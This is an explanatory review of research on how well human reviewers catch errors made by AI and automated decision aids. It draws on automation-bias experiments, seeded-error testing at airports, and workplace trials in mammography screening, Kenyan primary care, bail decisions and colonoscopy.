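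Uneven dropout may also have made the groups different. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the group with no questions and only 45 in the group with the assumptions questions. If less patient people dropped out, those who remained may have been unusually careful. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though the group that received them accepted the most faulty work, so staff feedback is a poor guide to which prompt to use.

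A simple reminder did no better in an older experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 144 students who operated a flight simulator with an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. On average, they followed 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six events it failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, perhaps because a reminder that appears every time doesn't indicate which instruction is wrong.

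### Explanations

An explanation can help if it makes an answer easier to check. Across five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task without help. For example, a head-scan tool that outlines a suspected bleed shows the radiologist where to look, but a fluent argument that a business idea will fail may give an evaluator nothing she can quickly verify.

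Researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested explanations on decisions of the second kind. According to a summary by the technology firm Okoone, 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 early-stage submissions to an MIT innovation challenge. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and some saw a recommendation with a written explanation. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts.

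Recommendations without explanations brought evaluators closer to the experts, but adding written explanations removed this benefit. Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 54% among those who worked without the AI, so the explanations did not increase agreement overall. They mainly made people more willing to follow a recommendation to reject. As a result, evaluators advanced fewer weak ideas but also rejected substantially more of the ideas that the experts wanted to keep.

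Whether that is harmful depends on the purpose. An investor looking for a few great ideas loses a lot by rejecting one, while a bank screening for fraud may accept more false alarms. The experts' view is also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knew which ideas would succeed. The researchers suggest testing a display that gives reasons both for and against each submission.

An explanation can also help people notice a problem without helping them solve it. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) describes an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton. A simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias, but their decisions were no better on average because they still had to work out the right answer. Feedback on their past decisions helped participants both recognise the bias and make better decisions.

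### Training and warnings

Skitka's experiment also tested training. One group of students learned that people tend to rely too heavily on automated aids, and so follow wrong instructions and miss events the aid does not announce. They also learned how to avoid both errors. On average, these students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check the aid. Students told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a statistically clear improvement.

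This is better than one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's verdict on training. But the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A wrong instruction may remind students of their training, whereas an event the aid misses gives them no reminder. The students also used the aid right after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Skitka did not measure whether the training made them reject more correct instructions.

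These students heard a description of the errors. Sterz and colleagues suggest going further by exposing trainees to the mistakes their own system makes. Walter's experiment came closer to this by showing participants how their decisions had turned out. Such feedback requires somebody to know the right answer, and Walter expects it to work best where the algorithm, the task and the reviewer stay the same. If a provider updates its model every few months, some of the lessons may become obsolete.

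A warning is easier to give than a course, but its effect depends on its content. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave participants in a hiring experiment an AI dashboard for choosing between applicants. Some received only general information, some also learned that the system could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants checked more when warned about errors, but the reminder of responsibility did not have this effect.

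Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and more capable people may do both. The warning also made participants rate their decisions more highly, which could be a problem if those decisions had improved less than they thought. By contrast, the hiring and lending professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment ignored a warning that their AI might discriminate. Kupfer and colleagues' warning may have worked because it gave people something to look for, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

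### Holding reviewers accountable

Supervisors can also tell reviewers that they will have to justify their work. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation.

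Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so these findings do not show that a supervisor can make people feel accountable. The best evidence that she can comes from *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a small simulated combat experiment in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. The result may not apply to a tool that is wrong only 1% of the time, because it gives people far less reason to check than an aid that is wrong 40% of the time.

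A supervisor can hold reviewers accountable for their process, by asking how they checked, or for the outcome, by asking whether they were right. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, accountability for outcomes led to more accurate forecasts than accountability for process, and the gap grew over time, though people held accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively.

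Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but reviewers may never learn about the silent errors they miss. Supervisors therefore tend to hold reviewers accountable for following a process, which reviewers can easily document without doing it well. To hold them accountable for outcomes, a supervisor needs cases where she already knows the right answer.

### Adding a second reviewer

Skitka also compared students working alone with students working in pairs. Both members of a pair had to monitor the instruments, and the co-pilot also had to solve arithmetic problems. The pairs followed as many wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the students working alone.

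Both students in a pair saw the aid's instructions, and each could leave some of the monitoring to the other, so the pairs did not provide two separate checks. Skitka cites earlier research in which people who had to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when they worked alone.

Many offices review AI output in sequence, with a manager signing after a colleague has approved it. The manager knows both the AI's answer and her colleague's, which gives her two reasons to agree. An independent reviewer sees neither until she has made her own decision, so she should catch more of the errors that the first reviewer misses. Independent review takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task and somebody has to settle disagreements. Some screening programmes accept the extra work and have two doctors read every image.

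A supervisor with less money can independently review a sample, which also gives her an estimate of the first reviewer's catch rate. Suppose she checks 500 loan decisions without seeing what the loan officer did, and finds 20 AI errors. If the officer had caught 12 of them, his estimated catch rate is 60%. This is probably too high, because it leaves out errors they both missed. With only 20 errors, the estimate is also uncertain by about 21 percentage points in either direction.

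### Slower work and fewer approvals

Under European rules, airport security staff may inspect X-ray images for at most 20 minutes before taking a break or changing tasks. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested whether they need to stop so soon. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, some of them with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Threat detection did not decline in either group, but those without breaks reported more distress.

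Buser then studied 22 screeners doing real work at an airport for four months. They could continue for up to an hour per session and stopped after about 35 minutes on average. Their catch rate fell over a session only when they inspected many images per minute. This result may be somewhat favourable because the researchers had told them to stop if they felt tired.

The findings support limits on pace more than a fixed limit of 20 minutes. They also seem to conflict with the steep fall in catches among Anthropic's testers. But a screener has to decide on every image and regularly finds banned items such as large bottles of liquid, whereas nearly all of a coding agent's requests are harmless. If a hospital slows the pace by halving the number of scans each radiologist reads per hour, it needs twice as many radiologist hours.

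Another way to reduce the load is to ask for fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations define what an agent may do alone, use automated checks for anything that needs no judgement, and save human approval for consequential steps. They do not test this design in an experiment.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. An automated check clears 900 and sends the other 100 to a human reviewer, including 9 of the harmful ones. About one in 11 of the requests she sees is harmful, instead of one in 100, and she can spend ten times as long on each. But the tenth harmful request goes ahead unreviewed. If she would have caught 6 of the 10 by reviewing everything, she has to catch more than two thirds of the 9 for the change to be worthwhile. That seems achievable with the extra time, but an employer would have to measure it.

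### Fake weapons in airport luggage

A supervisor who seeds errors into the work knows what reviewers should catch. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to the psychologist Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The best-studied version is threat image projection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it at airports. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records every hit and miss.

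In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport across four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. To find out, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance.

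| Reliability | Fake threats needed per screener, on average | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | Comparing groups, or a first indication |
| 0.8 | 214 | Minimum for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining |
| 0.9 | 481 | Preferable for decisions about individuals |

In the earlier years, when screeners still missed more than 10% of the fake threats, about 100 of these threats were enough to measure a screener's catch rate with a reliability of 0.7. Later, so many screeners scored near the maximum that it became harder to tell them apart. They may have improved or begun to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

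They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more real ones. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners missed real items more often than fake ones, so a screener who catches 90% of the fakes will probably catch less than 90% of real weapons.

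This is strong evidence that seeded errors can measure differences between reviewers, but it is less clear how much they improve detection. They should help, because people miss targets more often when targets are rare, and seeding makes them more common. In Buser's laboratory experiment, screeners caught more threats when half of the images contained one than when one in eight did. But they also raised more false alarms, and Buser concludes that they had become more willing to report a threat rather than better at recognising one. At an airport, a false alarm takes a few minutes of searching to resolve, but a reviewer of a very accurate AI could reject enough correct outputs to cancel out the benefit.

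Seeded errors can also mislead reviewers. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of the fake threat images for visual flaws. According to Buser and colleagues, about a third looked unrealistic, so a screener can sometimes spot the flaw without recognising the weapon. Screeners who see only fake threats may also assume that a bag is safe when the system indicates that it contains no fake. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep using covert tests.

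Staff may object to being tested in secret, especially if they are rewarded or penalised for their scores, as screeners are at some airports. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors for overseers of AI agents, but warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data for other purposes. They also mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people are judged by it. A reviewer could learn to look for planted errors and neglect the rest. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a change of task or retraining.

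### Deliberate mistakes in police reports

Draft One, an AI product from the police technology company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer is supposed to correct and sign. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes two safeguards. The draft contains gaps with instructions for the officer to insert missing details. A police department can also set the software to add absurd sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, to check whether officers read the draft. Axon's chief executive said that most agencies had turned this option down.

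An absurd sentence is much easier to spot than a fake gun in a suitcase. An officer who skims the draft may notice a squirrel but miss a plausible mistake. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, gives the example of someone who says "yeah" only to show that he is listening, which the AI could present as agreement or a confession. If a department tracked how often officers caught the squirrel, it would learn whether they had looked at the text, but not whether they had compared it with what happened. A squirrel left in the signed report could also embarrass the department in court. Airport software avoids this problem because the fake gun appears only on the screen.

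The department cannot easily use real corrections as a measure instead. EFF found in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep the first draft. Its logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about reviewing it, but not what the officer had changed. Axon had also told one department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports. A supervisor with these records could count signatures but could not calculate how often officers changed the drafts, let alone what share of the errors they caught.

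Stanley proposes that officers dictate their own accounts and have software transcribe them. This would preserve the officer's memory as evidence separate from the video, much as a radiologist's reading is separate from the tool's score when the radiologist reads the scan first.

### How many errors a supervisor needs

A supervisor who wants to estimate a catch rate can calculate how many errors she needs. If h is the catch rate and d the margin of error she will accept, the usual formula for 95% confidence is

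n = 1.96² × h(1−h) ÷ d².

She does not know h in advance, so she can use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 96.04, which rounds up to 97 errors. If she relied on natural errors from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer would have to check about 97 ÷ 0.02 = 4,850 outputs to see that many.

| Margin of error | Errors needed | Outputs needed if 2% are wrong |
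|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 97 | 4,850 |
| 5 points | 385 | 19,250 |

Another disadvantage of natural errors is that somebody has to find them. Rechecking 4,850 outputs at two minutes each would take about 162 hours, and the checker would have to miss nothing. With seeded errors, the supervisor knows from the start which outputs contain them.

Even with seeding, the test is slow. If 2% of outputs contain a seeded error and a reviewer handles 50 outputs a day, she needs 97 working days to see 97 seeded errors. At 5%, she needs 39. A higher share would shorten the test further, but it would take up more of her time and might change how she works, as it did with Buser's screeners.

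A department can get a result sooner by testing a team instead of one reviewer. If ten reviewers each get work containing ten seeded errors, the 100 tests are enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Each reviewer's own catch rate remains very uncertain, because ten tests leave a margin of about 31 points. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would therefore often be punishing someone for bad luck.

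Comparing two catch rates takes more data than estimating one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new prompt or training course had raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, a supervisor would need about 150 seeded errors before the change and 150 after it. Most teams could not detect a smaller improvement within a reasonable time.

These figures are reliable only if the seeded errors resemble real ones. The simplest way to make them similar is to reuse mistakes the tool has made. However, the supervisor only knows about mistakes that somebody noticed, so the test will probably contain too few of those that are hardest to notice.

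### Testing oversight before deployment

In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Walter argued that the Act should require such tests before anyone relies on human oversight of a high-risk system. The tests would be part of the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements. In the simplest version, testers would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. In The Parliament Magazine, he called for randomised controlled trials. The final Act does not expressly require such tests or trials.

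Like Green, Walter wants evidence for each use, but he is more hopeful that oversight can work. He would not allow anyone to rely on reviewers if a test showed that they failed to prevent any harm or added to it. He also argues that a system with biases that oversight cannot prevent should not be deployed in its current form.

The remedy depends on how review fails. Removing reviewers would reduce errors if they mostly replace correct outputs with wrong ones. But if they overlook a serious bias in the AI, removing them would leave the bias in place, and the provider would have to change or withdraw the system.

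The tests would be harder to run than the proposal suggests. Suppose a provider gives reviewers 500 cases with known answers, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewers catch 60 of the errors and reject 8 of the 400 correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time in real use, review at these rates would remove 12 errors per 1,000 outputs and add about 20. But 8 rejections are too few for a precise estimate. The true number of added errors could be from about 10 to 38, so the provider could not tell from the test whether review helps or harms. It would need about 3,000 correct outputs to estimate how often reviewers reject correct outputs to within half a percentage point.

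Another problem is that, to test reviewers efficiently, the provider has made one case in five wrong, compared with one in 50 at work. The higher error rate would probably make reviewers more suspicious than usual, as in many of the experiments. A test with the natural error rate would avoid this but would need thousands of cases. Work without an answer key, such as hiring, would be even harder to test.

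The provider also does not control the conditions that matter most. It could recruit rested radiologists and give them ten minutes per scan, while the hospital that buys the tool might allow only two. A test with the hospital's own staff at their normal pace would be more informative, but the provider usually has to complete its assessment before it can sell the tool.

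## Trials inside hospitals, courts and other workplaces

Some hospitals, clinics and courts have tested AI tools on real cases, with their own staff working at their normal pace. These trials can measure outcomes that laboratory studies cannot, such as how many women develop breast cancer in the two years after a clear mammogram.

A workplace trial usually compares one whole way of working with another, so the result depends on the AI, the staff, the workload and the software together. Suppose a doctor working alone is wrong in 5% of cases and an AI is wrong in 1%. If the hospital introduces the AI and the doctor signs whatever it produces, errors fall by 80% even though her check catches nothing.

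### One radiologist or two

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could be used to select which scans need a second reader. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for them.

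Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises the trial's earlier results, in which radiologists using AI had a 44% lower reading workload and detected 29% more cancers. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, a 44% cut leaves about 1.12 readings, so around one scan in eight had a second reader.

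Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show that the arrangement is safe, because a lone reader might still miss some of the dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

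| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than the standard rate. The best estimate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed. The press text on ecancer presents the 12% as a reduction the trial found, but the difference could easily be chance.

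The rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up would help separate the two.

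The most encouraging result for oversight comes from MASAI, where detection rose while the rate of false alarms stayed the same. The radiologists and the software together seem to have become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In contrast, the airport screeners in Buser's laboratory experiment caught more threats when threats were common, but only because they became more willing to report them.

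However, the software in the MASAI trial both chose the number of readers and pointed to suspicious areas, and the overall rates do not separate the two effects. A radiologist reading a scan alone can infer that the software rated it low-risk, which may make her less careful. Radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions, and some in MASAI may have done so too. If they did, the gains elsewhere outweighed the harm. MASAI is strong evidence for using an AI score to direct radiologists' limited attention in breast screening, but it does not provide a catch rate for radiologists reading alone.

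### Warnings for clinicians in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician makes the decision and an AI tool checks it. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training followed by a supervised internship. One of them, Njeri, told a reporter that she had heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). She credited the AI tool, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

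The tool, AI Consult, uses a language model from OpenAI to read the clinician's notes as she completes each part of the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. She can choose whether to open the bell. She must acknowledge the pop-up, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a report from Penda and OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the AI tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, using a procedure equivalent to random assignment. For the others, it ran the tool invisibly to record which warnings they would have received. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool.

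Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. They also judged only the written record, so some of the improvement may have come from fuller notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

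In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings, found them generally good, and began actively supporting the tool in March. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used it, and clinicians who ignored warnings received personal coaching. Many clinicians were surprised when managers showed them how their share of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'.

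Some obstacles were practical. When clinicians wrote up their notes late, the tool's warning came after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so managers coached them to write during the visit. An early version of the tool checked the notes only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

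The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards. The managers probably contributed to this, but engineers had also made the tool faster, and clinicians had had more time to learn it. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two periods also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Support did not reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved were doing worse again by the end.

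The managers' measure of unresolved warnings counts a clinician's correct refusal to change her diagnosis as a failure. When a visit ended with a red rating for the diagnosis, the physicians found a diagnostic error 46% of the time, compared with 21% when the rating was green. The warnings were therefore informative, but more than half of the diagnoses rated red were acceptable. If managers rank staff by this measure and the ranking affects pay or reputation, clinicians have a reason to change a correct diagnosis to clear a warning.

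*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial, run by a mostly different team, that tested whether AI Consult benefited patients. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

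Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Reviewers did rate diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

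Better decisions may have helped few patients because treatment rarely failed. Many primary care patients recover within two weeks even if their treatment was not ideal. The study would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Hospitals face the same difficulty when they test whether a human or automated check saves lives.

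An expert panel in the trial also judged how clinicians responded to individual AI outputs, which most workplace studies do not assess. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases.

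These clinicians mostly made the opposite mistake from the doctors in Pakistan who followed ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses. One likely reason is that the warning arrived after the clinician had already made a judgement. Reviewers who decide before seeing an AI's answer are harder to mislead, but they may also be harder to correct. The panel may also have been strict, since it had time to study each case, while the clinicians had a median of 11 minutes per consultation. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to promote the tool, so the low uptake may be closer to what an employer would see without the kind of support Penda's managers gave earlier.

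### A risk score at bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. From 2017 to 2019, the county tested whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment would improve these decisions. The score uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will commit a new crime, commit a violent one, or miss a court date. A fixed formula then combines these estimates with local considerations to produce a recommendation, which the judicial officer can ignore.

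The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then committed a new crime, or required cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released without it.

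Nobody can observe that second kind of mistake directly, because the person was not released without bail. But random assignment makes the half of cases with the score comparable to the half without it, so researchers can measure how much the score changes the number of these mistakes without knowing the total. Suppose 75 of every 100 people in each half would commit no new crime if released. If the judge releases 52 of these 75 with the score and 50 without it, she requires bail needlessly from 23 and 25 people respectively. The score has prevented two needless bail decisions per 100 people, and this difference would be the same if 70 or 80 people, instead of 75, would commit no new crime.

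The score did not significantly improve judges' decisions. Their decisions differed from its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when they could not see it, and about 6 percentage points less often when they could. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

To find out whether these departures were right, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the score recommended cash bail and where it recommended release. When it recommended bail, for example, a judge would be right to override it for people who would stay out of trouble if released. Seeing the score did not make judges clearly better at identifying these people.

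Following the score automatically would have required bail needlessly from substantially more people than the judges did. If a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as harmful as releasing someone who commits a new crime, judges without the score were clearly better than the score alone. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. The judges' discretion was therefore valuable as protection against a harsh tool, although the tool did little to improve their decisions. When the researchers gave the same information to Llama 3, an open-source language model, its recommendations were also harsher than the judges' decisions.

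These results come from interim data, and the researchers offer them mainly to illustrate their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the full trial, reports similar results. The score influenced decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the judge released 45% on a signature when she saw the score, compared with 58% when she did not. But 28% of people in the group whose scores the judge saw committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

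Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The score may have been poor at identifying risky people in Dane County, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave well under bail but badly without it.

If the second explanation is right, even a perfect reviewer could have prevented few crimes by overruling the score. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have causal power over the outcome, and a judge with full authority over bail may have little influence on what people do after release. An organisation could therefore spend a lot on improving a human check without reducing harm, because the decision under review has little effect on that harm.

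### Detection after the AI is switched off

A reviewer also has to be able to work when the AI fails or is unavailable, and Bainbridge feared that people would lose this ability through lack of practice. A study of colonoscopy in Poland is the best-known attempt to measure this loss in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen.

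Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

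Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure for examinations without AI was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The two groups of patients differed, however. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found about 31% lower odds of detection after exposure to AI. They could not fully adjust for the reason for each examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

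A more serious objection is that the doctors also became busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The later figure includes examinations with AI but leaves out the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who became busier without using it.

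The size of the medical harm is also unclear, because the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost unchanged at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of almost 28 years. If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may still have known how to recognise an adenoma but searched differently, perhaps by waiting for the software to mark something. A change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

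*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested for the same effect and did not find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

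| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with fewer than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. When they later worked without it, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor kept the improvement. The experienced doctors showed no statistically clear change.

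The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes 24% lower odds of detection after AI, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, but the Norwegian measure excluded the smallest, so doctors could have missed more of those without affecting it. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

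*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. This evidence is too weak to assume that doctors will lose skill, but it is enough reason for a hospital to keep measuring how well its doctors work without AI, especially if it relies on them to take over when the AI fails.

### Three months of reading students' chats

Reviewers can lose interest in the job even if they keep their skill. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant during a three-month lecture period. The assistant discussed exercises with 159 students. Alongside teaching and marking, each tutor read anonymised logs of these conversations, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations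 a week.

The tutors were on the loop, since the assistant answered students without waiting for them. By the time a tutor found a bad answer, the student had already read it. The tutors' feedback could only improve later answers. The team used it to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students.

The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload tolerable and had enough freedom in how they did the task. They disliked how repetitive it was, could not tell whether their feedback had any effect, and felt cut off from the students and from one another.

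The researchers made six changes to the software for the final weeks of the study. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and being able to share conversations with other tutors gave them a sense of community they valued. But the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that better software cannot solve this problem if reviewers never see how their feedback changes the system or helps the people who use it.

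The researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study does not show that bored tutors missed more. Eight people on one course also cannot represent reviewers in general. Still, the hiring and lending professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment similarly complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. A supervisor could address this with little effort by telling reviewers what happened to the faults they reported. Feedback might also make them better at the job, as it did in Walter's experiment.

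If tutors review only the conversations that look interesting, nobody may read the dull ones, which could just as easily contain an unnoticed error. A supervisor could let tutors choose some of the conversations they review and assign the rest at random.

### When reliance changes during the trial

A single average effect from a trial doesn't show whether a tool affects people differently on their first day with it than on their hundredth. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 addressed the possibility that behaviour changes with use. They propose four effects for researchers to measure.

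| Effect | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Using the tool for the first time, and never having used it |
| Habituation | Using it after long exposure, and using it for the first time |
| Global | Using it after long exposure, and never having used it |
| Skilling | Working without it after long exposure, and never having used it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose that a head-scan tool prevents 4 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans when radiologists first use it, but that they then check less carefully and miss 3 more. The global effect is 1 fewer missed bleed per 1,000 scans. A hospital that knows only this figure might conclude that the tool is nearly useless. It would do better to find out why radiologists became less careful and try to prevent it.

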